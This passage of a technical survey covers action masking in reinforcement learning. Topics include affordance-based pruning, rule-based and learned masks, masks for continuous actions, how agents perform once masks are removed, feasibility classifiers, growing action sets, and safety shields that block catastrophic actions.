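A similar trade-off applies to agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for an action that an environment makes possible for a particular animal. For example, water affords swimming to a fish.

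*What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a way of pruning. Each action has an intent, which is the outcome it is supposed to have. The affordance set contains every state-action pair whose actual outcome distribution is within a total variation distance of $\epsilon$ from the intended one. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. An affordance set can include actions that are possible but unwise. For example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who should be going to bed.

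The agent estimates a model for the pairs in the set, treats all other pairs as impossible, and plans with the result. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the plan falls short of the optimal return by no more than

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal{AF}|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the amount of data, $|\mathcal{AF}|$ is the size of the affordance set, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal given that set. The square-root term grows with the size of the set and shrinks with more data, so pruning helps most when data is scarce.

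The formula has no separate term for a needed action missing from the set. With perfect intents and unlimited data, it equals zero, which can be correct only if the set still contains an optimal action wherever the agent needs one. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that a very small set may come with a poor intent model, in which case the harm from over-pruning would appear in $\epsilon$.

Their experiments show that loss more directly. On a 19-by-19 grid, they gave the actions in each state a random chance of success between 0.1 and 1, and kept an action only in states where its chance of success met a threshold. With 25 to 200 short trajectories, an intermediate threshold gave the best plans. A lower threshold left the agent with poor estimates of too many actions, and a higher one removed actions it needed. With more data, larger action sets became better.

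### Pruning games by hand

Atari games are a good test of hand-made pruning because many need fewer actions than the full joystick offers. Its nine positions and fire button make 18 actions. In 2020, Kanervisto and colleagues compared this full set with each game's minimal set, which has four actions in Breakout, six in Space Invaders and Q\*bert, and nine in Enduro and Ms. Pac-Man. Over five training runs per game, they found no clear overall difference. In Enduro, agents with all 18 actions did better than those with nine, although the extra actions added nothing new.

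As in the three-step example, Space Invaders has 18 actions in the full set and six in the minimal one, but pruning didn't bring anything close to a 27-fold improvement. This is probably because the removed actions are duplicates. The player's cannon moves only sideways, so pushing the joystick up and left should do the same as pushing it left. If so, each of the six useful actions has three versions, and a random choice among all 18 still produces each effect a sixth of the time. The chance of finding a particular three-step sequence is then 1 in 216 with either set.

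Pruning mattered more in StarCraft II, a strategy game with hundreds of basic commands, many of which also take settings such as screen coordinates. Kanervisto and colleagues tested four small tasks from the game. In the two that involved building an economy or an army, masking unavailable commands helped a lot, and removing unnecessary ones helped further. The smallest command sets raised scores even at the start of training, when the policy was random. In the other two tasks, collecting objects and winning a small battle, neither kind of pruning helped.

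Whether extra movement buttons helped depended on the game. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game, every agent that could move backward learned more slowly than those that couldn't. In the harder Doom scenarios, where the agent had to find medical kits or fight monsters, agents with more buttons did better.

Kanervisto and colleagues advise developers to start with only the necessary actions, then add others once the agent can learn, if it needs them. This fits the regret formulas, in which a small action set helps most early in training and the limit it places on performance matters more later.

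### Masks based on human rules

Removing buttons from a game requires only a rough idea of what they do. Stappert and colleagues used three industrial problems to test masks that encode more detailed knowledge.

In the first, cars arrive at a paint shop in random order, and the agent uses a buffer of parallel lanes to rearrange them so that the shop changes colour less often. Two of the masks force moves that are provably optimal, such as releasing a car that matches the current colour, so they don't limit how well the agent can do. Another forces the agent to store a car behind one of the same colour, which is sensible but not provably optimal. With the largest buffer, an agent with all the masks caused about half as many colour changes as an agent with none. With the smallest buffer, there was almost no difference.

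The second problem is to keep a company's electricity use below a limit of 1.24 units all day. The agent can turn off the air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, but only three times a day, and it finds out whether it succeeded only at the end of the day. Without a mask, the trained agents never succeeded. An agent that chooses "on" and "off" with equal probability uses up its three shutoffs in about six steps, or an hour and a half, so it has little chance to learn that they would be more useful at the peak.

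The mask allowed "off" only when the forecast for the next period was above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.6 or lower made no difference. With a threshold of 1.2, the agent succeeded on every day when the forecasts were perfect, and on 34% of days with the noisiest forecasts.

This mask must sometimes be wrong when forecasts are noisy. At the highest noise level, forecast errors had a standard deviation of 0.4, so if the true load were 1.3, the forecast would fall below 1.2 about 40% of the time and the mask would forbid the action the agent needed. Yet at that noise level, a looser threshold of 0.8, which makes this mistake less often, produced no successes. The stricter mask further reduced the best performance the agent could achieve, but without it the agent got nowhere near that limit.

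In the third problem, managing an inventory, masks do harm as well as good. The rule of thumb is to order enough to bring the stock, including orders on their way, up to a fixed level. One mask keeps orders within 10 units of that amount, and the other permits any order of at least that amount. Holding an item for one period costs 1. The table gives the average cost per period.

| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Within 10 units of the rule | At least the rule's order |
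|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The rule gets closer to optimal as lost sales become more expensive. When losing a sale costs no more than holding an item for one period, letting the stock run out can be worthwhile. The second mask prevents this by forbidding orders below the rule's suggestion. It raised costs by 16% when delivery times were random.

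When a lost sale cost 4, the masked agents did about 2% to 5% better. A mask can't improve the best policy available to an agent, so the unmasked agents must not have reached their best policy after a million training steps. Stappert and colleagues trained one policy for each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A mask based on an imperfect rule can keep an agent from finding better actions. One proposed solution is to develop masks that adjust as the agent learns.

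### Masks learned from experience

When nobody can specify a suitable mask, the agent can try to learn one, but a learned mask will contain mistakes. If the mask wrongly keeps a useless action, the agent wastes time trying it but can eventually learn to avoid it. The agent may run out of training first, as the unmasked agents did in the electricity problem, and valid action suppression can make the delay very long. If the mask wrongly removes a useful action, more training of the policy doesn't help, because the agent no longer tries the action and so collects no evidence that the mask is wrong.

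The action elimination network that Zahavy and colleagues introduced in 2018 tries to avoid wrongly removing actions. While their agent played Zork, one network learned the value of each command and another learned to predict which commands the game would reject. The agent removed a command only when

$$\text{predicted rejection} - \text{margin of uncertainty} > \ell$$

where $\ell$ was 0.6 in the experiments. The margin is wide when the agent has rarely tried the command in similar situations. With a prediction of 0.9 and a margin of 0.4, for example, the command stays available. It disappears once further attempts have brought the margin below 0.3.

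If the expected rejection signal is a linear function of fixed features of the state, this rule removes no valid action with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of times the agent tries an invalid action grows only logarithmically with training. The Zork agent didn't strictly meet these conditions because its features came from a network that was still learning, so Zahavy and colleagues refitted the linear model at intervals.

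In one part of the game, the agent had 215 commands and did about as well as an agent with a hand-picked list of 35. In the full game, the agent reached 39 of a possible 350 points with 131 commands taken from a guide to solving Zork. With 1,227 commands it reached 16, and doubling the training to two million steps brought no improvement. The elimination network evidently did not make up for the longer list. One likely reason is that Zork rejects only commands that don't work, whereas the list from the guide also leaves out commands that work but don't advance the game.

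*No Prior Mask* (2023) needs no rejection signal. It groups actions with similar effects and keeps one from each group. Two actions count as similar if the KL divergence between their next-state distributions is below a threshold $\epsilon$. These distributions are hard to compare directly when the states are images, so the method trains a network to predict which action led from one state to the next. If the network can't distinguish two actions, they probably have the same effect.

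One test used a grid of four rooms, with up to 32 copies of the action "right" and one each of up, down and left. With 32 copies, an agent choosing at random would go right 91% of the time. These copies distort exploration, unlike the evenly spread duplicates in Space Invaders. As their number grew, a standard deep Q-learning agent learned more slowly or failed, while the agent with the learned mask still learned quickly. In larger mazes, a mask learned with one target also worked for a different target, because the mask depends on what actions do and not on the reward.

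The paper proves that merging similar actions reduces the return by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

and recommends a threshold between 0.05 and 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum reward of 1 per step and a threshold of 0.05, the bound is about 3,100. The highest possible return is only 100, so at these settings the bound offers no protection.

Merging actions could go wrong when the outcome that matters is rare. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of opening a safe and another has a 0.1% chance, and they are otherwise identical. The divergence between them is about 0.014 in one direction and 0.007 in the other, so the method would merge them even at its strictest recommended threshold. It would keep one of them arbitrarily, and if it kept the worse one, the agent would be ten times less likely to open the safe on each attempt.

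*Learning State-Specific Action Masks for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also merges actions with the same effect, but it compares their rewards as well as their next states, so it can distinguish two actions that lead to the same state with different rewards. It also removes actions that leave the state unchanged. Taken literally, this rule would remove "stay" from an agent that is rewarded for staying in place. The paper reports faster learning and better performance in mazes, Atari games and µRTS.

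Both methods rely on what the agent has experienced. An agent that has never held a key will find that "open" does nothing at any locked door. A mask trained on that experience could keep removing "open" after the agent picks up a key. Zabounidis and colleagues note that earlier work on learned elimination does not measure how much harm such errors do. They expect the errors to matter most for rare but essential actions and little for common ones, such as moving in some direction.

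Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) trained a mask together with the policy. Their system learns to translate complex observations into symbolic facts and uses them to identify infeasible actions. They report much better sample efficiency and substantially fewer rule violations. Some violations remain, so the learned mask must still let some forbidden actions through.

### Masking continuous actions

Many machines take continuous commands, such as the thrust of a rotor or the torque on a joint. A mask for these commands has to describe a permitted region, because a list of ones and zeros can't cover infinitely many commands. In 2024, Stolz and colleagues developed three ways to do this for convex regions (those without dents or holes).

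Their ray mask shrinks the whole action space to fit inside the permitted region. It draws a line from the centre of the region, $c$, through the network's chosen action, $a$, and moves the action along that line:

$$a' = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{permitted}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a-c)$$

The two $\lambda$ values are distances from the centre in the direction of $a$, the first to the edge of the permitted region and the second to the edge of the full action space. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, but only those from 0 to 0.5 are currently permitted, so the centre is 0.25. A command of 1 becomes 0.5, −1 becomes 0, and 0 becomes 0.2. The network can output any command from −1 to 1, and the motor always receives a permitted one.

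The generator mask describes the region as a zonotope, a shape formed by adding line segments. The network sets how far to go along each segment, and any combination gives a permitted action. The distributional mask is closest to ordinary masking, but drawing actions from the masked probabilities requires a long random walk. In a task with six action dimensions, this made computation about 170 times slower than with no mask, so Stolz and colleagues left the method out of that test.

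Ten agents were trained for each method and task. In a task of steering around an obstacle, 70% of the action space was permitted on average. Unmasked agents averaged a return of −71, while agents using the three masks averaged between −20 and 19. In a task of stabilising a four-rotor drone, only 25% was permitted, and the unmasked agents learned nothing useful.

Describing the permitted region with a simple shape introduces further errors. For a simulated two-legged robot, Stolz and colleagues limited the combined size of the commands to its six joints, to represent a battery with limited power. They approximated the permitted region with a zonotope that fits inside it, so the agent can never exceed the power limit but loses some commands that were within it. Zahavy and colleagues instead designed their rule to err toward keeping too many commands, since a useless command in Zork does no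 damage. In early experiments by Stolz and colleagues, a rougher zonotope with 12 segments instead of 36 removed even more permitted commands. The generator mask still did better than the ray mask with 12 segments, but it did worse with 36, probably because the network then had to choose 36 numbers at every step.

The robot's results also depend heavily on what the masked agents are compared with. More than 92% of possible commands break the power limit, and the simulator ended an episode as soon as an agent broke it. Under that rule, unmasked agents averaged a return of 1.2, compared with 1,942 for agents with the ray mask. Stolz and colleagues also trained agents without any power limit. These agents did slightly better than the ray-masked ones, and the mask would have removed almost all the commands they used.

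## What a trained agent does when its mask is removed

A mask that removes only useless actions doesn't limit how well an agent can do, but the agent may still depend on it. Behind a mask, an action's probability depends only on how its logit compares with the other permitted logits. Adding the same number $c$ to every permitted logit in a state leaves the masked policy unchanged. Without the mask, the same change multiplies the odds of choosing a forbidden action by $e^{-c}$:

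$$\frac{F}{1-F} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{-c}\,\frac{F}{1-F}$$

In the corner of Taxi's grid, the half-trained network put 0.67 of its probability on forbidden actions. Adding 3 to the logits of the permitted actions would lower this to 0.09, and subtracting 3 would raise it to 0.98. All three versions would behave identically with the mask on, so measuring their returns under the mask can't distinguish them. The only way to find out how an agent behaves without its mask is to inspect its unmasked probabilities or run it without the mask.

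### Harvesting without a mask

Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from agents that had learned to harvest resources in µRTS. The table compares these agents with and without the mask, and with the best agents trained with a penalty instead.

| Map | Return with mask | Return with mask removed | Dependence gap | Invalid units chosen per episode, mask removed | Best return with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
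| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 81 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 14.1 | 137 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 166 | 1 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 22.6 | 151 | 0.5 |

On the smallest map, agents trained with a small penalty did better than mask-trained agents whose mask had been removed. On the other three, the mask-trained agents did much better even without their mask, because the penalised agents had hardly learned to harvest. The dependence gap was largest on the two largest maps, where the mask had also helped the agents most.

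The agents had still learned something about which units they could command. On the 24×24 map, choosing squares at random would pick a valid unit less than once in a 200-step episode, while the mask-trained agent did so about 49 times. Training probably raised the logits of squares where the worker spends its time, because the mask usually left a choice between the base and the worker, and only the worker can harvest. Squares that never hold one of the agent's units get no direct gradient, so their logits end up lower by comparison.

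Wasted orders also reduce the return less than proportionally. On the 4×4 map, 41% of orders went to an invalid unit, but the return fell by only 16%. The nearby mine seems to run out at a return of 40, since the only agents to exceed that crossed the map for more resources. An efficient agent can therefore empty the mine with steps to spare, so some wasted orders need not lower its return.

These gaps come from removing a partial mask. During training, the agents had to choose the type and direction of each order without a mask, so they had already practised those choices.

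### A repeat with worse results

Hou, Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same four maps with twice as much training (*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Their mask-trained agents did much worse without the mask, harvesting a little on the 4×4 map and earning nothing on the others.

The team's run logs, published online as *Drhou's workspace*, include the 4×4 map. The four seeds' final returns without the mask appear to be 1.8, 3.0, 8.1 and 15.6, compared with Huang and Ontañón's average of 33.5. These agents gave an average of about 182 of their 200 orders to an invalid unit, usually one that belonged to someone else.

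The penalised agents did better than Huang and Ontañón's. With a penalty of 0.01 points, they earned more than 30 on both the 4×4 and 10×10 maps, whereas Huang and Ontañón's had scored 0.5 at best on the 10×10 map. The extra training may explain the improvement. On both of these smaller maps, the penalised agents now beat the agents trained with a mask and tested without it, so the map size at which masking becomes the better preparation is not a fixed property of the game.

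Hou and colleagues expected ordinary masking to fail this test because it optimises only the masked policy, but that doesn't explain why their agents did so much worse than Huang and Ontañón's. Masked training may constrain the forbidden logits so little that small differences in software, or longer training, can leave them at almost any value.

Kristensen and Burelli (2020), in *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, found a similar failure in Lily's Garden, a game in which players tap groups of matching coloured pieces. Their agent chooses among 117 squares. They trained it on five levels, then tested it without the mask on those five and six others. They measured "competence" by drawing squares from the policy without replacement until one was valid, then dividing one by the average number of draws. An average of two draws gives a competence of 0.5.

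With its mask removed, the mask-trained agent was less competent than a random one and tended to try invalid squares first. Its training had also broken down after about 1.5 million steps, so the mask may not be the only cause. Another agent received the mask as part of its input but could still choose any square. It trained stably and learned faster, but it still needs something to compute the mask whenever it plays.

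Developers can remove a mask by accident. Stable-Baselines3 Contrib warns users of its masked PPO to use special functions to evaluate agents. Anyone who uses the standard functions will test the agent without its mask and may conclude that training failed.

### The collapse in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues reported the largest drops, which occurred when they replaced the true mask with a predicted one after training. In Craftax, the returns of agents trained with only a mask fell from between 30 and 46 to −0.9, whichever network they used. Returns fell from about 19 or 20 to between −0.8 and −0.9 in Craftax-Classic, and from nearly 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3 in Corridor-5. The Corridor-5 result suggests that the agents still reached the staircase in some episodes.

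These numbers may not show what the agents would do with every action available. The main text describes the test as removing the mask, but an appendix attributes the collapse to the mask-only agents never having trained a feasibility classifier. If the test used an untrained classifier, it measured how the agents perform with a bad mask, which may have blocked actions they needed.

The collapse is suspiciously large. Craftax adds 0.1 points for each health point gained and subtracts 0.1 for each one lost, so an agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing gets a return of −0.9. But an invalid action in Craftax does nothing, and the tested agents sampled their actions from the policy's probabilities. An agent that wasted half its steps on invalid actions would be slower and more exposed to monsters, but it could still use the other half to gather wood. It is surprising that three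 quite different networks all dropped to the same score, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero.

The µRTS experiments are a cleaner test because all the units were available. The collapse was also less complete, at least in Huang and Ontañón's version.

### What the network does where an action is invalid

Zabounidis and colleagues found more direct evidence by recording how much probability the hybrid network put on "descend" where descending was impossible. During the first 200 million steps of training, the mask-only network gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in these places, compared with 0.023 for a uniform choice among 43 actions. It had learned to value descending but not to reserve it for ladders.

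The mask can make such a network appear to have learned when to descend. Suppose the network gives "descend" a probability of 0.4 in every state, and on a ladder the other permitted actions share 0.1 and the forbidden ones share 0.5. The mask removes the forbidden actions, which raises the probability of descending to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Everywhere else, the mask removes "descend". The agent then usually descends on ladders and never tries to elsewhere, although the network gives the action the same probability in every state.

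Without a mask, an agent with these probabilities would waste a third to a half of its steps on "descend" alone. This would seriously hurt its performance, but not nearly enough to explain a return of −0.9.

The mask-only network's features also correlated strongly between valid and invalid states, at about 0.75 to 0.85 for "descend". Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that masking does not require the network to learn features that distinguish valid states from invalid ones.

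But a high correlation doesn't prove that the network lacks this information. In a layer of 256 units, 255 could behave the same way in both kinds of state while the last one signalled a ladder. The correlation could be close to 1, yet that one unit would be enough to tell exactly where descending was possible. Craftax's observations list the type of every visible tile, so the information about ladders reaches the network. The probabilities are stronger evidence because they show that the policy makes little use of that information.

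### Training a network to predict the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues propose a feasibility classifier as a remedy, which estimates the probability that each action is valid. The classifier shares hidden layers with the policy, so training it also changes the features the policy uses.

During training, the game supplies the true mask, which restricts the agent's actions and also provides the correct answers for the classifier. The total loss is

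$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of prediction and was 10 in the main experiments. After training, the software permits every action whose estimated probability of being valid is above 0.5. This predicted mask takes the place of the true one.

Most of the classifier's predictions are easy, since few actions are valid in any given state, so focal loss gives uncertain predictions far more influence. It multiplies the usual loss for each prediction by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. The factor is 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.16 when $p$ is 0.6.

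But focal loss still treats a mistake about an action that the policy would never choose like a mistake about its favourite. The KL-balanced loss adds a weight for each action:

$$w_a = \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl|\log \pi_{\text{true}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{pred}}(a \mid s)\bigr|$$

Here $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the policy with the true mask applied, and $\pi_{\text{pred}}$ is the policy with the predicted mask applied. The calculation gives forbidden actions a logit of −20 instead of minus infinity to keep the logarithms finite, then scales the weights to sum to one.

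The taxi in the corner shows the effect. The table gives the unscaled weight for three possible mistakes, assuming the classifier makes only one of them.

| Mistake | Unmasked probability of the action | Weight of that action |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting north | 0.52 | 11.0 |
| Forbidding pick up | 0.19 | 3.9 |
| Forbidding south | 0.07 | 1.4 |

Driving north gets the largest weight because the network would choose it most often if the mask allowed it. The same weighting makes the classifier focus on cases such as "descend", which the mask-only network favoured in the wrong places.

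The next table gives the returns without the true mask. The classifier agents used their predicted masks, and the agents in the last column trained and played with no mask.

| Environment | Network | Mask and focal classifier | Mask and KL-balanced classifier | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax | Plain | 13.7 | 28.6 | 26.9 |
| Craftax | Recurrent | 27.5 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| Craftax | Hybrid | 21.2 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
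| Craftax-Classic | Plain | 15.3 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Craftax-Classic | Recurrent | 14.8 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| Craftax-Classic | Hybrid | 17.6 | 18.4 | 19.2 |
| Corridor-5 | Plain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Corridor-5 | Recurrent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Corridor-5 | Hybrid | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the KL-balanced loss, the agents did about as well as those that had never had a mask. In Craftax, the hybrid network scored 43.2 with its predicted mask, against 43.9 for the agent that had never had one, which Zabounidis and colleagues describe as a 2% drop. But the same hybrid agent scored 48.8 with the true mask, so replacing that mask with the predicted one lowered its score by 11%. The same replacement lowered the recurrent network's score by 4% and barely changed the plain network's (28.7 to 28.6).

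The classifier was about 99% accurate, but Craftax requires 43 predictions in every state. If errors were independent and equally likely for every action, about 35% of states would contain at least one. The harm also depends on which actions the errors affect. A classifier that always forbids an action valid in only one state in a thousand is 99.9% accurate for that action, but if the action is "descend", the agent never leaves the first floor. Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether a predicted mask is good enough.

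Mask prediction also needs enough weight in the training loss. When Zabounidis and colleagues varied this weight, $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 20, prediction accuracy was about 97% at 0.1 and over 98% at 5 or more. The return with the predicted mask was within 5% of the return with the true mask when $\lambda$ was at least 5, but the difference was larger at 0.1 and 1.

An explicit predictor has a practical advantage over a policy that has learned to avoid invalid actions by itself, because developers can compare the predictor's output with the true mask before they deploy the agent, and correct particular mistakes. But training the predictor requires accurate labels, and Zabounidis and colleagues expect noisy labels to make its predictions worse. These experiments also used games that describe their state in symbols, and the researchers note that learning from images may work differently.

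### What masking adds to the classifier

If an agent can manage without the true mask because it predicts which actions are valid, it may not need a mask during training. Zabounidis and colleagues tested this in Craftax by training a hybrid network with a classifier but no mask. Its predictions were 99% accurate, the same as those of a network trained with both. The two agents also performed equally well when each played with its own predicted mask.

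The mask sped up training. The agent with only a classifier needed 400 million steps to recover from valid action suppression and catch up. As "descend" recovered, the correlation between the network's features on and off the ladder fell from about 0.75 to 0.3. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the delay to how rare ladders are, since the classifier needs enough examples of them to distinguish the two kinds of state.

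Training with both also helps if the true mask will still be available afterwards, since that combination earned the highest return in Craftax. An agent that can train only briefly may need the mask to learn anything useful in time. But masking showed no benefit in this experiment for an agent that trained for a billion steps and then had to rely on its own predictions.

Using the mask adds little overhead, because the classifier needs the true mask for its labels anyway. But the experiment covers only one game and one type of network, so the answer could differ where recovery from suppression takes longer.

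### Learning from actions the agent never takes

A network can also learn to avoid forbidden actions without trying them or using a separate classifier, depending on how training uses the mask.

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, chooses moves by searching a tree of possible futures with a learned model of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2019) masked illegal moves only at the root of this tree, where the real game supplies the list of legal moves. Deeper in the tree there is no mask. They explain that the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games.

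MuZero can learn to avoid illegal moves because it trains its policy network's unmasked probabilities to match the share of the search that each move received at the root. The mask at the root keeps illegal moves out of the search, so their target is zero. The gradient for an illegal move's logit is $0 - \pi(i \mid s)$, which lowers the logit until the network gives the move almost no probability. In ordinary masked policy gradient training, that gradient is exactly zero because the loss uses the masked probabilities.

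Hou and colleagues bring the unmasked probabilities into policy gradient training with a composite objective:

$$J(\pi') - c\,\Phi(\pi)$$

Here $J(\pi')$ is the expected return of the masked policy, and $\Phi(\pi)$ is the forbidden mass summed over an episode. When $c$ is positive, training rewards the agent for getting a high return with the mask on and for relying on the mask less. A penalty in the reward requires the agent to take a forbidden action, but the software can calculate $\Phi(\pi)$ from the mask and the network's output without the agent taking one.

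Hou and colleagues don't use a fixed $c$, however. They choose one that makes the composite gradient equal to the gradient of naive masking, in which the agent acts with the masked probabilities but updates the unmasked ones. The connection follows from the definition of a masked probability:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \pi'(a \mid s) + \log(1-F)$$

Let $A$ be the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. Differentiating both sides and multiplying by $A$ gives

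$$A\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = A\,\nabla \log \pi'(a \mid s) - \frac{A}{1-F}\,\nabla F$$

The left side is the naive gradient. The first term on the right is the correct masked gradient, and the second changes the probability mass on forbidden actions. The coefficient is therefore $c = A/(1-F)$.

This coefficient is positive only when the action turned out better than expected. After a disappointing action it is negative, and the update raises the total probability of forbidden actions, the kind of drift Wang and colleagues found in language models. Hou and colleagues say the method optimises the masked and unmasked policies at the same time, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The method may work in µRTS because rewards are positive and an untrained agent tends to underestimate them, so early advantages are mostly positive.

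In µRTS, Hou and colleagues report that agents trained with the composite objective kept a return of roughly 30 without their mask, but in the logs for the 4×4 map, two seeds reached 33, one reached 18.4 and one only 1.1. The logs also show that these runs had no entropy bonus, whereas the runs with ordinary masking had a coefficient of 0.01, so the two sets of runs differ in both objective and entropy bonus.

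Hou and colleagues had more success with what they call an off-policy method. The agent again acts behind the mask, but training aims to improve the unmasked policy, and it weights each action by the ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

where "old" means the policy that collected the data. On the 4×4 map, the final returns without the mask were between 39.7 and 40 in all four seeds. Only about 28 of the 200 orders in an episode went to an invalid unit, and more than half of those went to a unit that was still busy with its last order. Hou and colleagues found that this method did best overall once the mask was gone.

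PPO's limit on updates probably explains much of this success. For a permitted action, the ratio starts at $1-F$, where $F$ is the forbidden mass. Once a ratio is more than 0.2 away from 1, PPO discards any update that would push it further away. If the forbidden mass is above 0.2, the ratio starts below 0.8, so PPO discards updates that would lower the action's probability and keeps those that would raise it. Permitted actions can therefore gain probability at the expense of forbidden ones, but not the reverse, until the forbidden mass falls to about 0.2. The composite method measures its ratio from the old unmasked policy, so its ratio starts at 1 and it has no such bias.

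The training curves fit this explanation. Hou and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the policy that acted and the policy being trained, which started high and gradually fell. For a masked policy and its unmasked version, this divergence equals $-\log(1-F)$, so the curve rises and falls with the forbidden mass $F$.

### Widening the action set during training

Another approach is to start with a small set of actions and add the rest during training. By the end, the agent has practised with all of them, so nobody has to remove a restriction afterwards.

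*Growing Action Spaces* (Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2019) uses a series of action sets, each containing the one before. The agent learns a separate value function for each set. At the start of an episode, it picks one set and uses only the actions in it. The experience updates the value functions for that set and every larger one, since the larger sets also contain the actions it used. A schedule gradually shifts the choice towards the larger sets.

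Each new action has a "parent" in the smaller set, which is the most similar action already there. The estimated value of a new action starts from that of its parent:

$$Q_{\ell+1}(s,a) = Q_\ell\bigl(s,\text{parent}(a)\bigr) + \Delta_\ell(s,a)$$

Here $\ell$ is the level of the set and $\Delta_\ell$ is a learned correction that starts out small. For example, when a half-strength push becomes available, the agent's initial estimate of its value is about the same as for a full-strength push in the same direction.

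Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on Acrobot and Mountain Car, two standard control problems that require an agent to build up momentum. The agent earned a point for reaching the goal and received a small penalty for each push, depending on its strength. An agent limited to strong pushes learned to reach the goal but built up a large penalty. An agent that could use every push from the start almost never found the goal, and learned to avoid penalties by hardly pushing. An agent whose set of pushes grew during training found the goal early with strong pushes, then switched to a slower route with gentler ones.

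The harder test was StarCraft battles with 50 to 100 units on each side. At first, all the agent's units had to follow the same order. Later, the agent could split them into two groups of nearby units, and then four. Agents that always had a single group learned quickly but stopped improving early, because one group can't surround an enemy. Agents that started with four groups struggled to find good tactics, especially when outnumbered. Agents that progressed from one group to four consistently beat both.

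When Farquhar and colleagues removed the link through which new actions inherited their values from the parent, performance dropped more than in any of their other variations. Widening the set further, to eight or more groups, slightly lowered the final win rate, possibly because the groups became too small for the network to represent well.

*Mix&Match* (Czarnecki, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2018) widened an agent's choices from nine actions to 756 in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. The agent followed a mixture of two policies, one for each action set, and training adjusted the balance between them. The small set made learning faster but limited final performance. In the run shown in the paper, the agent switched entirely to the large set early on, so it needed the restriction only at the start.

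A more recent system, described in *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (2026), uses a mask to widen the action set in four stages. Its agent moves through a space to build a structured description of the objects in it, choosing how far to turn and how far to move from as many as 504 combinations. The agent advances to the next stage when its progress levels off, or after a fixed amount of training if it doesn't. The settings also include a temporary doubling of the entropy bonus, which probably helps the agent try its new actions, since a policy that has become confident in the old ones might otherwise keep choosing those.

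These studies show that an agent can benefit from a restriction early in training without permanently limiting its performance. They provide less evidence about invalid actions, because the actions they add are mostly finer versions of actions that already worked. If an agent loses a validity mask halfway through training and already puts a probability of 0.4 on "descend" everywhere, it has to learn where descending is impossible. But it would also have visited ladders by then and learned where they lead, so the action might be less vulnerable to suppression than in an agent that never had a mask. None of these experiments tests removing a validity mask midway through training, or the simpler method of withholding it in a random share of training episodes.

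## What an agent learns when destructive actions are blocked

Withholding a mask in some training episodes would do little harm in µRTS, where an invalid order wastes a single step. It would be a bad way to teach a robot about stairs, because an agent can't safely practise without its constraint layer when its actions can wreck a machine or injure someone.

Blocking a destructive action is worthwhile even if the agent never learns why it is blocked. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues call an action catastrophic if a human overseer would find it unacceptable even at the start of training. They point out that an agent with no model of its environment learns to avoid such an action only after trying it, or something similar, and getting a bad result. This is tolerable in a game, where the agent can start again after walking into lava, an action Zabounidis and colleagues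 count as invalid.

### Acting before the harm

A shield often has to block an action well before anything goes wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot water tank. The agent controls the inlet valve and tries to minimise energy use. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. If the agent opened the valve at 95 litres while nobody was using water, the tank could overflow before the agent was allowed to close it. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

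Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before training, from the safety rules and a rough model of the tank. They treat the problem as a game against the environment. The shield permits an action only if the agent could still keep the tank safe, however the water flowed. The model doesn't need to include energy use, which the agent learns about by trial and error.

Shielded agents found the best policy for the tank much sooner than unshielded ones. A shielded simulated car never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score but prevented every violation of two safety rules. Alshiekh and colleagues say their corrective shields have to stay on after training.

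### Masking, replacing and projecting

Suppose a delivery robot at the top of a flight of stairs can turn back, wait, or drive on and be destroyed.

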